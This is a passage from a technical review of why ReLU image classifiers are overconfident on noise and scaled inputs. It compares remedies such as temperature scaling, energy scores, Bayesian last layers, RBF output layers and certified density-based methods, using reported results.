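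But correcting the low confidence on familiar pictures also raises confidence on unfamiliar ones. With ten classes, a logit vector of length 0.49 can give a confidence of at most 0.16. Suppose all familiar pictures had logit vectors of length 1.48 pointing in the best possible direction. Raising their confidence to 0.947 would require a temperature of about 0.31, which would raise the limit for a vector of length 0.49 to 0.37. This rough calculation shows that part of the low confidence on unfamiliar pictures comes from making every answer less confident.

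The evidence that LogitNorm reduces overconfidence on noise is indirect, because Wei and colleagues used Gaussian noise only to choose the temperature τ and tested only on pictures. LogitNorm also doesn't prevent overconfidence on scaled inputs, because a ReLU network's unnormalized logits still grow as the input gets larger.

### Smaller networks with fewer ReLUs

Tang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Simplification Is All You Need Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, attribute overconfidence to networks that are more complex than their task requires. They first use knowledge distillation, in which a smaller network learns to imitate a larger one, and then remove selected ReLUs so that negative values pass through there instead of becoming zero. They report that each change reduces overconfidence on out-of-distribution inputs and that the combination outperforms earlier methods.

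This fits Guo and colleagues' suggestion that larger networks tend to be more overconfident. But distillation may also help because the smaller network usually learns from the larger one's probabilities. These are softer than ordinary labels, so part of the benefit could be similar to that of mixup. Training an equally small network on ordinary labels would help separate the two explanations.

Removing ReLUs is more likely to help by changing which functions the network learns in and around the training data than by removing the source of the overconfidence. Softmax regression has no ReLUs, yet it also made confident mistakes on noise in Goodfellow and colleagues' test. The scaling theorem still applies to a network with fewer ReLUs.

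### Training on noise before real data

A network can be overconfident before it is trained. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, fed random noise to untrained ReLU networks and found that the networks were highly confident and favored certain classes.

The usual way of choosing starting weights can produce this. For ReLU layers, a common rule sets each weight's variance to 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer. If the input is standard normal noise and the output layer follows the same rule, the logits have a standard deviation of about 1.4. Ten such logits typically give a confidence of roughly 0.4, about four times the 0.1 that an even split would give. Similar average activations could explain why the network prefers certain classes, as they could in trained networks.

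Cheon and Paik's remedy is a warm-up on Gaussian noise with random labels before the real training. Because the labels are random, the network can't learn to predict them for new noise. The average cross-entropy over random labels equals the penalty in Outlier Exposure, and it is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability. After the warm-up, confidence on noise was close to chance, and the network had almost stopped favouring certain classes. Confidence also fell towards chance on CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, which the network had not yet seen.

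They then trained six-layer networks on 4,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, ten with the warm-up and ten without. Without the warm-up, average confidence on new photographs was clearly higher than accuracy. With it, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and accuracy was also higher. The warm-up reduced calibration error at every network depth and training set size they tested, and it helped most for deep networks trained on few images. They also report lower confidence on OOD inputs after training on real data.

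Random initialization can't be the only cause of miscalibration, so Cheon and Paik overstate its role when they call it the underlying cause. Their own ordinary networks became worse calibrated as the training set shrank and the network grew. It is also unclear how much the noise itself contributes. Shrinking the output layer's starting weights would bring confidence close to chance without any warm-up, so a comparison with that method would show whether the network learns something useful from noise or only benefits from starting with small logits.

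According to KAIST's press release *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure” … Reducing Overconfidence and Improving Reliability*, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in April 2026, and the method should work with nearly all deep learning models. That broad applicability is still a prediction, because the calibration experiments described here used small, fully connected networks. The warm-up, unlike CEDA, also ends before training on real images begins, and nothing in the later training penalizes confidence on noise if it rises again.

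## Can a different confidence score or output layer solve the problem?

A different score or output layer can solve the problem for scaled inputs and partly solve it for noise. Some output layers provably keep confidence low far from the training data, and one also limits how high a search near a noise image can push the confidence. Methods that only process the logits differently take less work but offer neither guarantee.

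### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling does not reduce accuracy and takes almost no computing time. But it only divides the logit gaps by a fixed number, so they grow more slowly and confidence still approaches 1 as inputs are scaled up.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, tested temperature scaling on images of uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.987 on these images, and 0.984 after temperature scaling. On photographs of scenes, which were not multiplied, temperature scaling lowered the average confidence from 0.745 to 0.669 but raised the AUROC only from 0.919 to 0.922.

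On MNIST, temperature scaling made the overconfidence worse, raising average confidence on pictures of clothing from 0.663 to 0.752. The temperature that best fitted the digits was evidently below 1, which widens every gap between logits.

A temperature that depended on the input could work. It would have to grow faster than the scaling factor α, so that every gap between logits, once divided by the temperature, shrank towards zero.

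### Scores from the raw logits

A detector can also ignore softmax and use the logits directly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose the energy score:

E(x) = −log(e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Energy-based detection classifies an input as OOD if its negative energy, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, falls below a threshold. The maximum-logit score from *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) is the highest logit. For K classes, the negative energy exceeds this score by at most ln K, which is about 2.3 for ten classes, and by almost nothing when one logit is much larger than the others.

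The logarithm of the confidence is the highest logit minus the negative energy, so the common level of the logits cancels. Both new scores keep that level. In this ten-class example, softmax gives inputs A and B the same confidence, but the energy score separates them:

| Input | Highest logit | Each other logit | Confidence | Negative energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1 | 0.9996 | 11.0 |
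| B | 7 | −3 | 0.9996 | 7.0 |
| B, multiplied by 2 | 14 | −6 | 0.99999998 | 14.0 |

Liu and colleagues show a real pair much like A and B. A classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a confidence of 1.0 and an image of a house number a confidence of 0.99, but the two images had negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

The last row of the table shows the weakness of these scores. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every logit, so B now scores as more familiar than A. Both scores grow without saturating along any ray on which at least one logit grows. Far enough out, a scaled input scores as more familiar than any training image.

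This also weakens the claim by Liu and colleagues that the energy score is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. A standard formula turns energies into a density proportional to e^(−E(x)). Along such a ray, e^(−E(x)) grows without limit, whereas the density of real data should decrease far from the data. The formula can give a proper density on images with valid pixel values, but ordinary training doesn't require that density to match the true one.

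Cross-entropy doesn't determine the common level of the logits, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves the loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that training still raises the negative energy of familiar images. Each gradient step pushes the correct logit up and the others down, and the negative energy depends mostly on the highest logit. Training tends to have this effect but doesn't guarantee it.

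The energy score still helped a CIFAR-10 classifier detect unfamiliar pictures. Across six sets of them, none of which was noise, it lowered the average FPR at 95% TPR from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and for pictures of textures it fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

Liu and colleagues also trained the classifier further, penalizing energy that was too high on familiar images or too low on outlier images. This penalty sets the common level directly. The average FPR fell to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure with the same source of outliers.

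The maximum logit also helps when there are many classes, because it can stay high even when similar classes split the confidence. Suppose a photograph gets a logit of 15 for each of two similar dog breeds and 0 for 998 other classes. Its confidence is only 0.5, which makes it look unfamiliar, but its maximum logit is still 15. In tests with hundreds of classes, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that the maximum logit outperformed earlier detectors in every large-scale task they tried. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) still calls it a strong baseline.

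### Measuring disagreement between networks

Another approach is to ask several networks and measure how much they disagree. They can be an ensemble, meaning networks trained separately, or copies of one network with different parts switched off by dropout. Ulmer and Cinà prove that four common measures of uncertainty settle at fixed values as one input feature grows without limit:

- the highest average class probability
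- the class variance, which is how much the networks' probabilities for a class vary, averaged over the classes
- the predictive entropy, which is how evenly the average prediction is spread over the classes
- the mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual networks

They assume a finite number of ReLU networks and scale one feature while holding the others fixed. They also assume that each network's matrix V has no zero entries in the region the input finally reaches.

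The proof has three steps. First, the input ends up in one unbounded linear region of each network, by the same argument as for rays. Second, because V has no zeros, every logit rises or falls without limit, and softmax saturates, so changes to the input have less and less effect on each network's probabilities. Third, all four measures depend only on those probabilities, so they stop changing too.

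The second step also requires the growing feature's column of V to have no duplicate entries, as in Ulmer and Cinà's result for a single network. Otherwise the gap between two logits can stay constant, and softmax may not saturate.

The conclusion still holds, and it doesn't need the assumption about zeros. In the final region, every logit gap is a straight-line function of the growing feature. Each gap therefore rises without limit, falls without limit or stays constant, and in all three cases the probabilities approach fixed values.

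A score that settles at a fixed value far from the data can still be useful. Suppose five networks are each certain of a class there. If three choose one class and two choose another, the average confidence is 0.6 and the mutual information is 0.67, which shows clear disagreement at any distance. If all five choose the same class, the confidence is 1 and the mutual information is 0, exactly as for an easy training image. The RBF network of Hein and colleagues also settles at a fixed value, which is the ideal one: an even spread over the classes.

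The theorem therefore shows that these measures can't keep rising with distance, but not that they end up too low. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the final level depends on disagreement. In their plots for the two crescents, most methods had large open regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent for an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

### Uncertainty about the last layer's weights

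A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a probability distribution and averages its predictions over those distributions. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that doing this in the last layer alone keeps confidence below 1 for scaled inputs, at least with two classes.

With two classes, one logit z is enough, and its sigmoid is the probability of the first class. Let z = w · h, where h is the feature vector and the weight vector w has a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The logit then has mean μ · h and variance hᵀΣh. Averaging the sigmoid over this distribution gives approximately

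sigmoid( μ · h / √(1 + (π/8) hᵀΣh) )

The square root works like a temperature that depends on the input. If the weights are very uncertain in the direction of h, the square root is large and the confidence is low.

As an input moves out along a ray, its features eventually take the form αu + c, with u and c fixed. The mean of the logit then grows in proportion to α, but so does its standard deviation. Their ratio levels off, and the confidence approaches a limit of

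sigmoid( |μ · u| / √((π/8) uᵀΣu) )

The numerator is at most ‖μ‖‖u‖, and uᵀΣu is at least λ‖u‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance in the direction where the weights are most certain. The length of u cancels, which leaves a bound for every input:

limit of the confidence ≤ sigmoid( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ) )

The bound is always below 1, but the limit can still be above 0.5, the even split. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and λ = 1, the bound is 0.96. With λ = 0.01 instead, it differs from 1 by only about 10⁻¹⁴, so a network could satisfy the theorem and still be badly overconfident. The confidence approaches 0.5 only if the mean of the logit grows more slowly than its standard deviation.

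Kristiadi and colleagues obtained Σ with a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. The distribution has more variance in directions where the loss is flat, because the training data hardly constrain the weights there. The method needs no retraining, and with two classes and the formula above, it does not change the predicted class. A single setting, the variance assumed before seeing any data, controls the overall uncertainty. They chose this variance to keep confidence high on held-out familiar images and low on uniform noise.

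Their proof covers two classes, but they also tested classifiers with ten and 100. The table gives the MMC on uniform noise multiplied by 2,000, and the AUROC with uncertain last-layer weights:

| Training data | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Uncertain last layer | AUROC, uncertain last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.096 |
| SVHN | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.275 | 0.996 |
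| CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.174 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.059 | 0.999 |

Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that all their Bayesian methods perform well on these inputs, but this doesn't hold in the MNIST row, where the digit classifier remained almost certain about the noise. Making the weights in every layer uncertain worked better on MNIST, with an MMC of 0.556 and an AUROC of 0.973.

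The version with uncertainty in all layers is much slower. It took 151 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.7 seconds with an uncertain last layer and 1.2 seconds with the ordinary network. Fitting the last-layer distribution took another 23 seconds, but this is done only once.

The method also lowers confidence on familiar images. In a test with two CIFAR-10 classes, average confidence fell from 0.989 to 0.506 on noise multiplied by 100, and from 0.963 to 0.764 on familiar images. The gain in ranking was small on ordinary unfamiliar images. For the ten-class CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC for scenes rose from 0.919 to 0.927.

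The Laplace approximation may also understate uncertainty, because it describes only weights near one solution. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) constructed sets of inner weights that fit the training data equally well but gave distinctly different predictions on new inputs. Their networks were small and predicted numbers, so this is only indirect evidence about image classifiers.

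### Infinitely many ReLUs

Later in 2020, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig removed the remaining gap between the limit and an even split, in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. The logit's variance grows like α² in the earlier method. They added a zero-mean random term whose variance grows like α³.

Infinitely many ReLUs produce this growth. Along one input axis, place units max(0, x − c) at evenly spaced points c from zero outwards, and give each an independent random weight with mean zero. At position x, only the units with c below x are on, and each contributes variance in proportion to (x − c)². As the spacing shrinks, the total becomes

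σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

where σ² sets the scale. With finitely many units, all of them are eventually on, and the total grows only like x². With infinitely many, more units keep switching on further out. A mirrored set covers negative values, and the method averages the variance over all input dimensions.

The mean of the logit still grows like α, but its standard deviation now grows like α^1.5. Their ratio shrinks like 1/√α, so the confidence approaches 0.5. For K classes, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that every class's probability tends to 1/K for every nonzero input. Their proof approximates the network as linear in its weights and uses a second approximation similar to the sigmoid formula above.

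The next table shows the difference for two classes. The logit has mean 2α, and the uncertain last layer gives it a variance of α². The infinite ReLUs add 0.1α³ to that variance.

| Scaling factor α | Ordinary network | Uncertain last layer | With infinite ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 100 | Almost exactly 1 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | Almost exactly 1 | 0.96 | 0.53 |

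The added variance is tiny near the training data, so this version hardly affects images with ordinary pixel values. To help with those images, Kristiadi and colleagues also placed infinite ReLUs on the activations of the hidden layers. An unfamiliar picture may be close to the training images in its pixel values but far from them in its activations.

They tuned the scale of the added variance in two ways, with familiar images alone or with smoothed noise as well. The table gives the FPR at 95% TPR, averaged over five OOD datasets:

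| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2% | 17.8% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble | 23.0% | 11.3% | 51.0% | 74.7% |
| Uncertain last layer | 24.8% | 15.7% | 29.8% | 69.5% |
| Infinite ReLUs, tuned on familiar images | 3.9% | 13.8% | 29.6% | 65.8% |
| Infinite ReLUs, tuned with noise as well | 3.6% | 9.6% | 24.2% | 63.0% |

The improvement on MNIST is large, but on CIFAR-100 the best version still accepts 63% of the unfamiliar inputs. The extension adds little computing time to a Bayesian network that already averages several predictions. Tuning with noise slightly worsened calibration on familiar images, because one scale setting per layer can't give high variance to outliers and low variance to training images close to them.

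### Why these results agree with Ulmer and Cinà

Ulmer and Cinà's theorem is compatible with Bayesian remedies because averaged confidence can settle at a fixed value well below 1. They list the last-layer method among the promising remedies.

Suppose we draw many sets of last-layer weights for the example in the table. Far from the data, each sampled network's confidence approaches 1, but the networks don't all predict the same class. About 98% predict the first class, so the average confidence in that class levels off near 0.98. The sigmoid formula gives 0.96 because it is an approximation. Ulmer and Cinà predict this convergence to a fixed value, and Kristiadi and colleagues predict that the limit is below 1.

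With infinitely many ReLUs, the random term eventually outweighs the trained logits. Each sample still gives one class nearly all the probability, but which class it is is close to random, so the average over samples approaches an even split between the classes. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem covers only finite networks, so it doesn't apply here.

### Distances to class centers

An RBF output layer gives each class a distance instead of a logit. LeNet-5, an early digit network, had one before softmax layers became standard. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, place such a layer on top of an ordinary ReLU network, which turns the image into a feature vector h. The distance for class k is

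d_k = ‖A_kᵀh + b_k‖ₚᵖ

where the matrix A_k and the vector b_k are learned, and p is 1 or 2. The network predicts the class with the smallest distance, or rejects the input if even that distance exceeds a threshold.

The threshold is essential because softmax can give a confident prediction even when the input is far from every class. If the distances for two classes are 100 and 110, applying softmax to the negative distances gives the nearer class a probability of 0.99995. If d_k is the ordinary squared distance to a class center, the term ‖h‖² appears in every class's distance and cancels in softmax, leaving a standard linear output layer that is just as overconfident as before.

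LeNet-5's loss function implies a remedy that still outputs probabilities. The remedy adds a constant e^(−λ) to the denominator of softmax, as if there were an extra class at distance λ from every input. With λ = 50, this extra class gets almost all the probability in the example.

A threshold should also reject most scaled inputs. Along a ray, the features grow as αu + c, so every distance grows without limit unless A_kᵀu is zero for some class. Habib Zadeh and colleagues didn't test the method on scaled inputs or images of static, and they concede that it can fail because of feature overlap, which Pearce and colleagues measured.

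The distance layer itself did not lower accuracy on MNIST. Without rejection, its best versions labeled about 99.2% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.06% for the same network with softmax. The threshold does lower accuracy, because it also rejects some real digits. Habib Zadeh and colleagues tested thresholds that lowered accuracy to 98% and 95%.

The tests used a search to alter digits so that a network would give them a chosen wrong label. An iterative search succeeded against the ordinary network for an average of 1.03 of the nine possible wrong labels per digit. The average for the RBF network was 3.93 at 98% accuracy and 1.09 at 95%, so the distance layer alone didn't help. After training with noisy digits, the RBF network's averages fell to 0.76 and 0.03, while the ordinary network's rose to 1.16.

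### Evidence that fades with distance

Other output layers estimate how common an input's features are in the training data. Cheng, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *PRESCRIBE*, describe one called the Natural Posterior Network. It starts from a default prediction and gives it a fixed weight n₀. It then estimates the density of the training data around the input's features and converts it into an amount of evidence n. For a classifier whose default is an even spread over K classes, the final probability of class k is

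(n₀ × 1/K + n × q_k) / (n₀ + n)

where q_k is the network's own prediction. With ten classes, n₀ = 1 and a network that is certain of its answer, evidence of 99 gives a confidence of 0.991. Evidence of 0.01 gives 0.109.

According to Cheng and colleagues, the density estimate is designed so that the evidence provably approaches zero far from the training data. When an input is scaled up, its features in the last linear region are αu + c, which go to infinity as α grows unless u is zero. If the estimated density falls to zero in every direction, the evidence does too, and the prediction returns to the default however large the logits become.

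This again protects only against unusual features, and the default prediction has to be cautious. Cheng and colleagues use a version of the method to predict the effects of altering genes in single cells, where the default prediction is typically an unaltered cell. Discarding low-confidence predictions improved accuracy by more than 3% over comparable methods.

### Certified low confidence around noise

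Meinke and Hein avoid the problem of overlapping features by estimating densities from the pixels. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), puts the mixture of two cases described at the start of this reference into practice. If D_in is the estimated density of familiar images at x and D_out is that of all other images, and both kinds are equally likely beforehand, the probability of class k is

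p_k = (q_k D_in + D_out/K) / (D_in + D_out)

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, with distances adjusted for how pixel values normally vary together. The densities and the classifier are trained together, using varied web images as the outliers. The mixture adds the same amount to each class, so it never changes their order.

The guarantee comes from making every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one. Wider Gaussians fade more slowly, so far from the data the ratio ρ = D_in/D_out shrinks to zero. Since q_k is at most 1,

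p_k ≤ (1/K) × (1 + Kρ)/(1 + ρ)

and the right-hand side tends to 1/K. The ReLU network may still be certain of its answer, but the answer no longer counts.

In high dimensions the change is abrupt. Suppose there are 784 pixels and one Gaussian of each kind, with the same center and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The narrow Gaussian is 2⁷⁸⁴ times as dense as the wide one at the center, but their densities are equal at a distance of about 38.1. If the network itself assigns probability 1 to one of ten classes, the confidence falls from about 0.99 at a distance of 37.9 to 0.12 at 38.2.

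The same bound covers whole regions. Any image within a distance R of a noise image is at most R closer to each familiar center than the noise image is, and at most R farther from each outlier center. Putting these worst-case distances into the two densities gives the largest possible ρ in the region, and so a limit on confidence there. The limit holds for every image in the region, so no search there can find one with higher confidence.

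Meinke and Hein took 200 uniform noise images and found the largest region around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 0.11, or 0.011 with 100 classes. None of these regions contained a training or test image. They then searched each region for the image on which a classifier was most confident, using 500 steps and 50 restarts. The search succeeded if the classifier's confidence on that image exceeded its median confidence on real images. In this experiment, ACET was trained on web images instead of smoothed noise.

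| Training data | Search success: ordinary | ACET | CCU | Test error: ordinary | ACET | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| SVHN | 100% | 3.0% | 0% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 5.6% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 3.5% | 0% | 23.3% | 25.2% | 25.9% |

ACET did almost as well, but without a guarantee. The search also succeeded every time against Outlier Exposure and against an ensemble of five networks. These methods detect unaltered noise well. On MNIST, Outlier Exposure had an AUROC of 1.000 on uniform noise, which fell to 0.352 after the search.

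CCU loses almost no test accuracy on four of the datasets, but its error on CIFAR-100 rose by 2.6 percentage points, contrary to Meinke and Hein's claim that it loses none. It adds little computation. For a CIFAR image, adjusting the distances takes roughly ten million multiplications, while the classifier itself takes hundreds of millions.

The certificate is less useful for unfamiliar photographs because their pixel statistics are similar to those of familiar ones. Both densities may be high around them, and the bound may then be too loose to matter. In ordinary tests, CCU raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC for CIFAR-100 photographs from 0.873 to 0.942. Outlier Exposure reached 0.953 with outliers from the same collection, which suggests the gain came from training on outliers and not from the densities.
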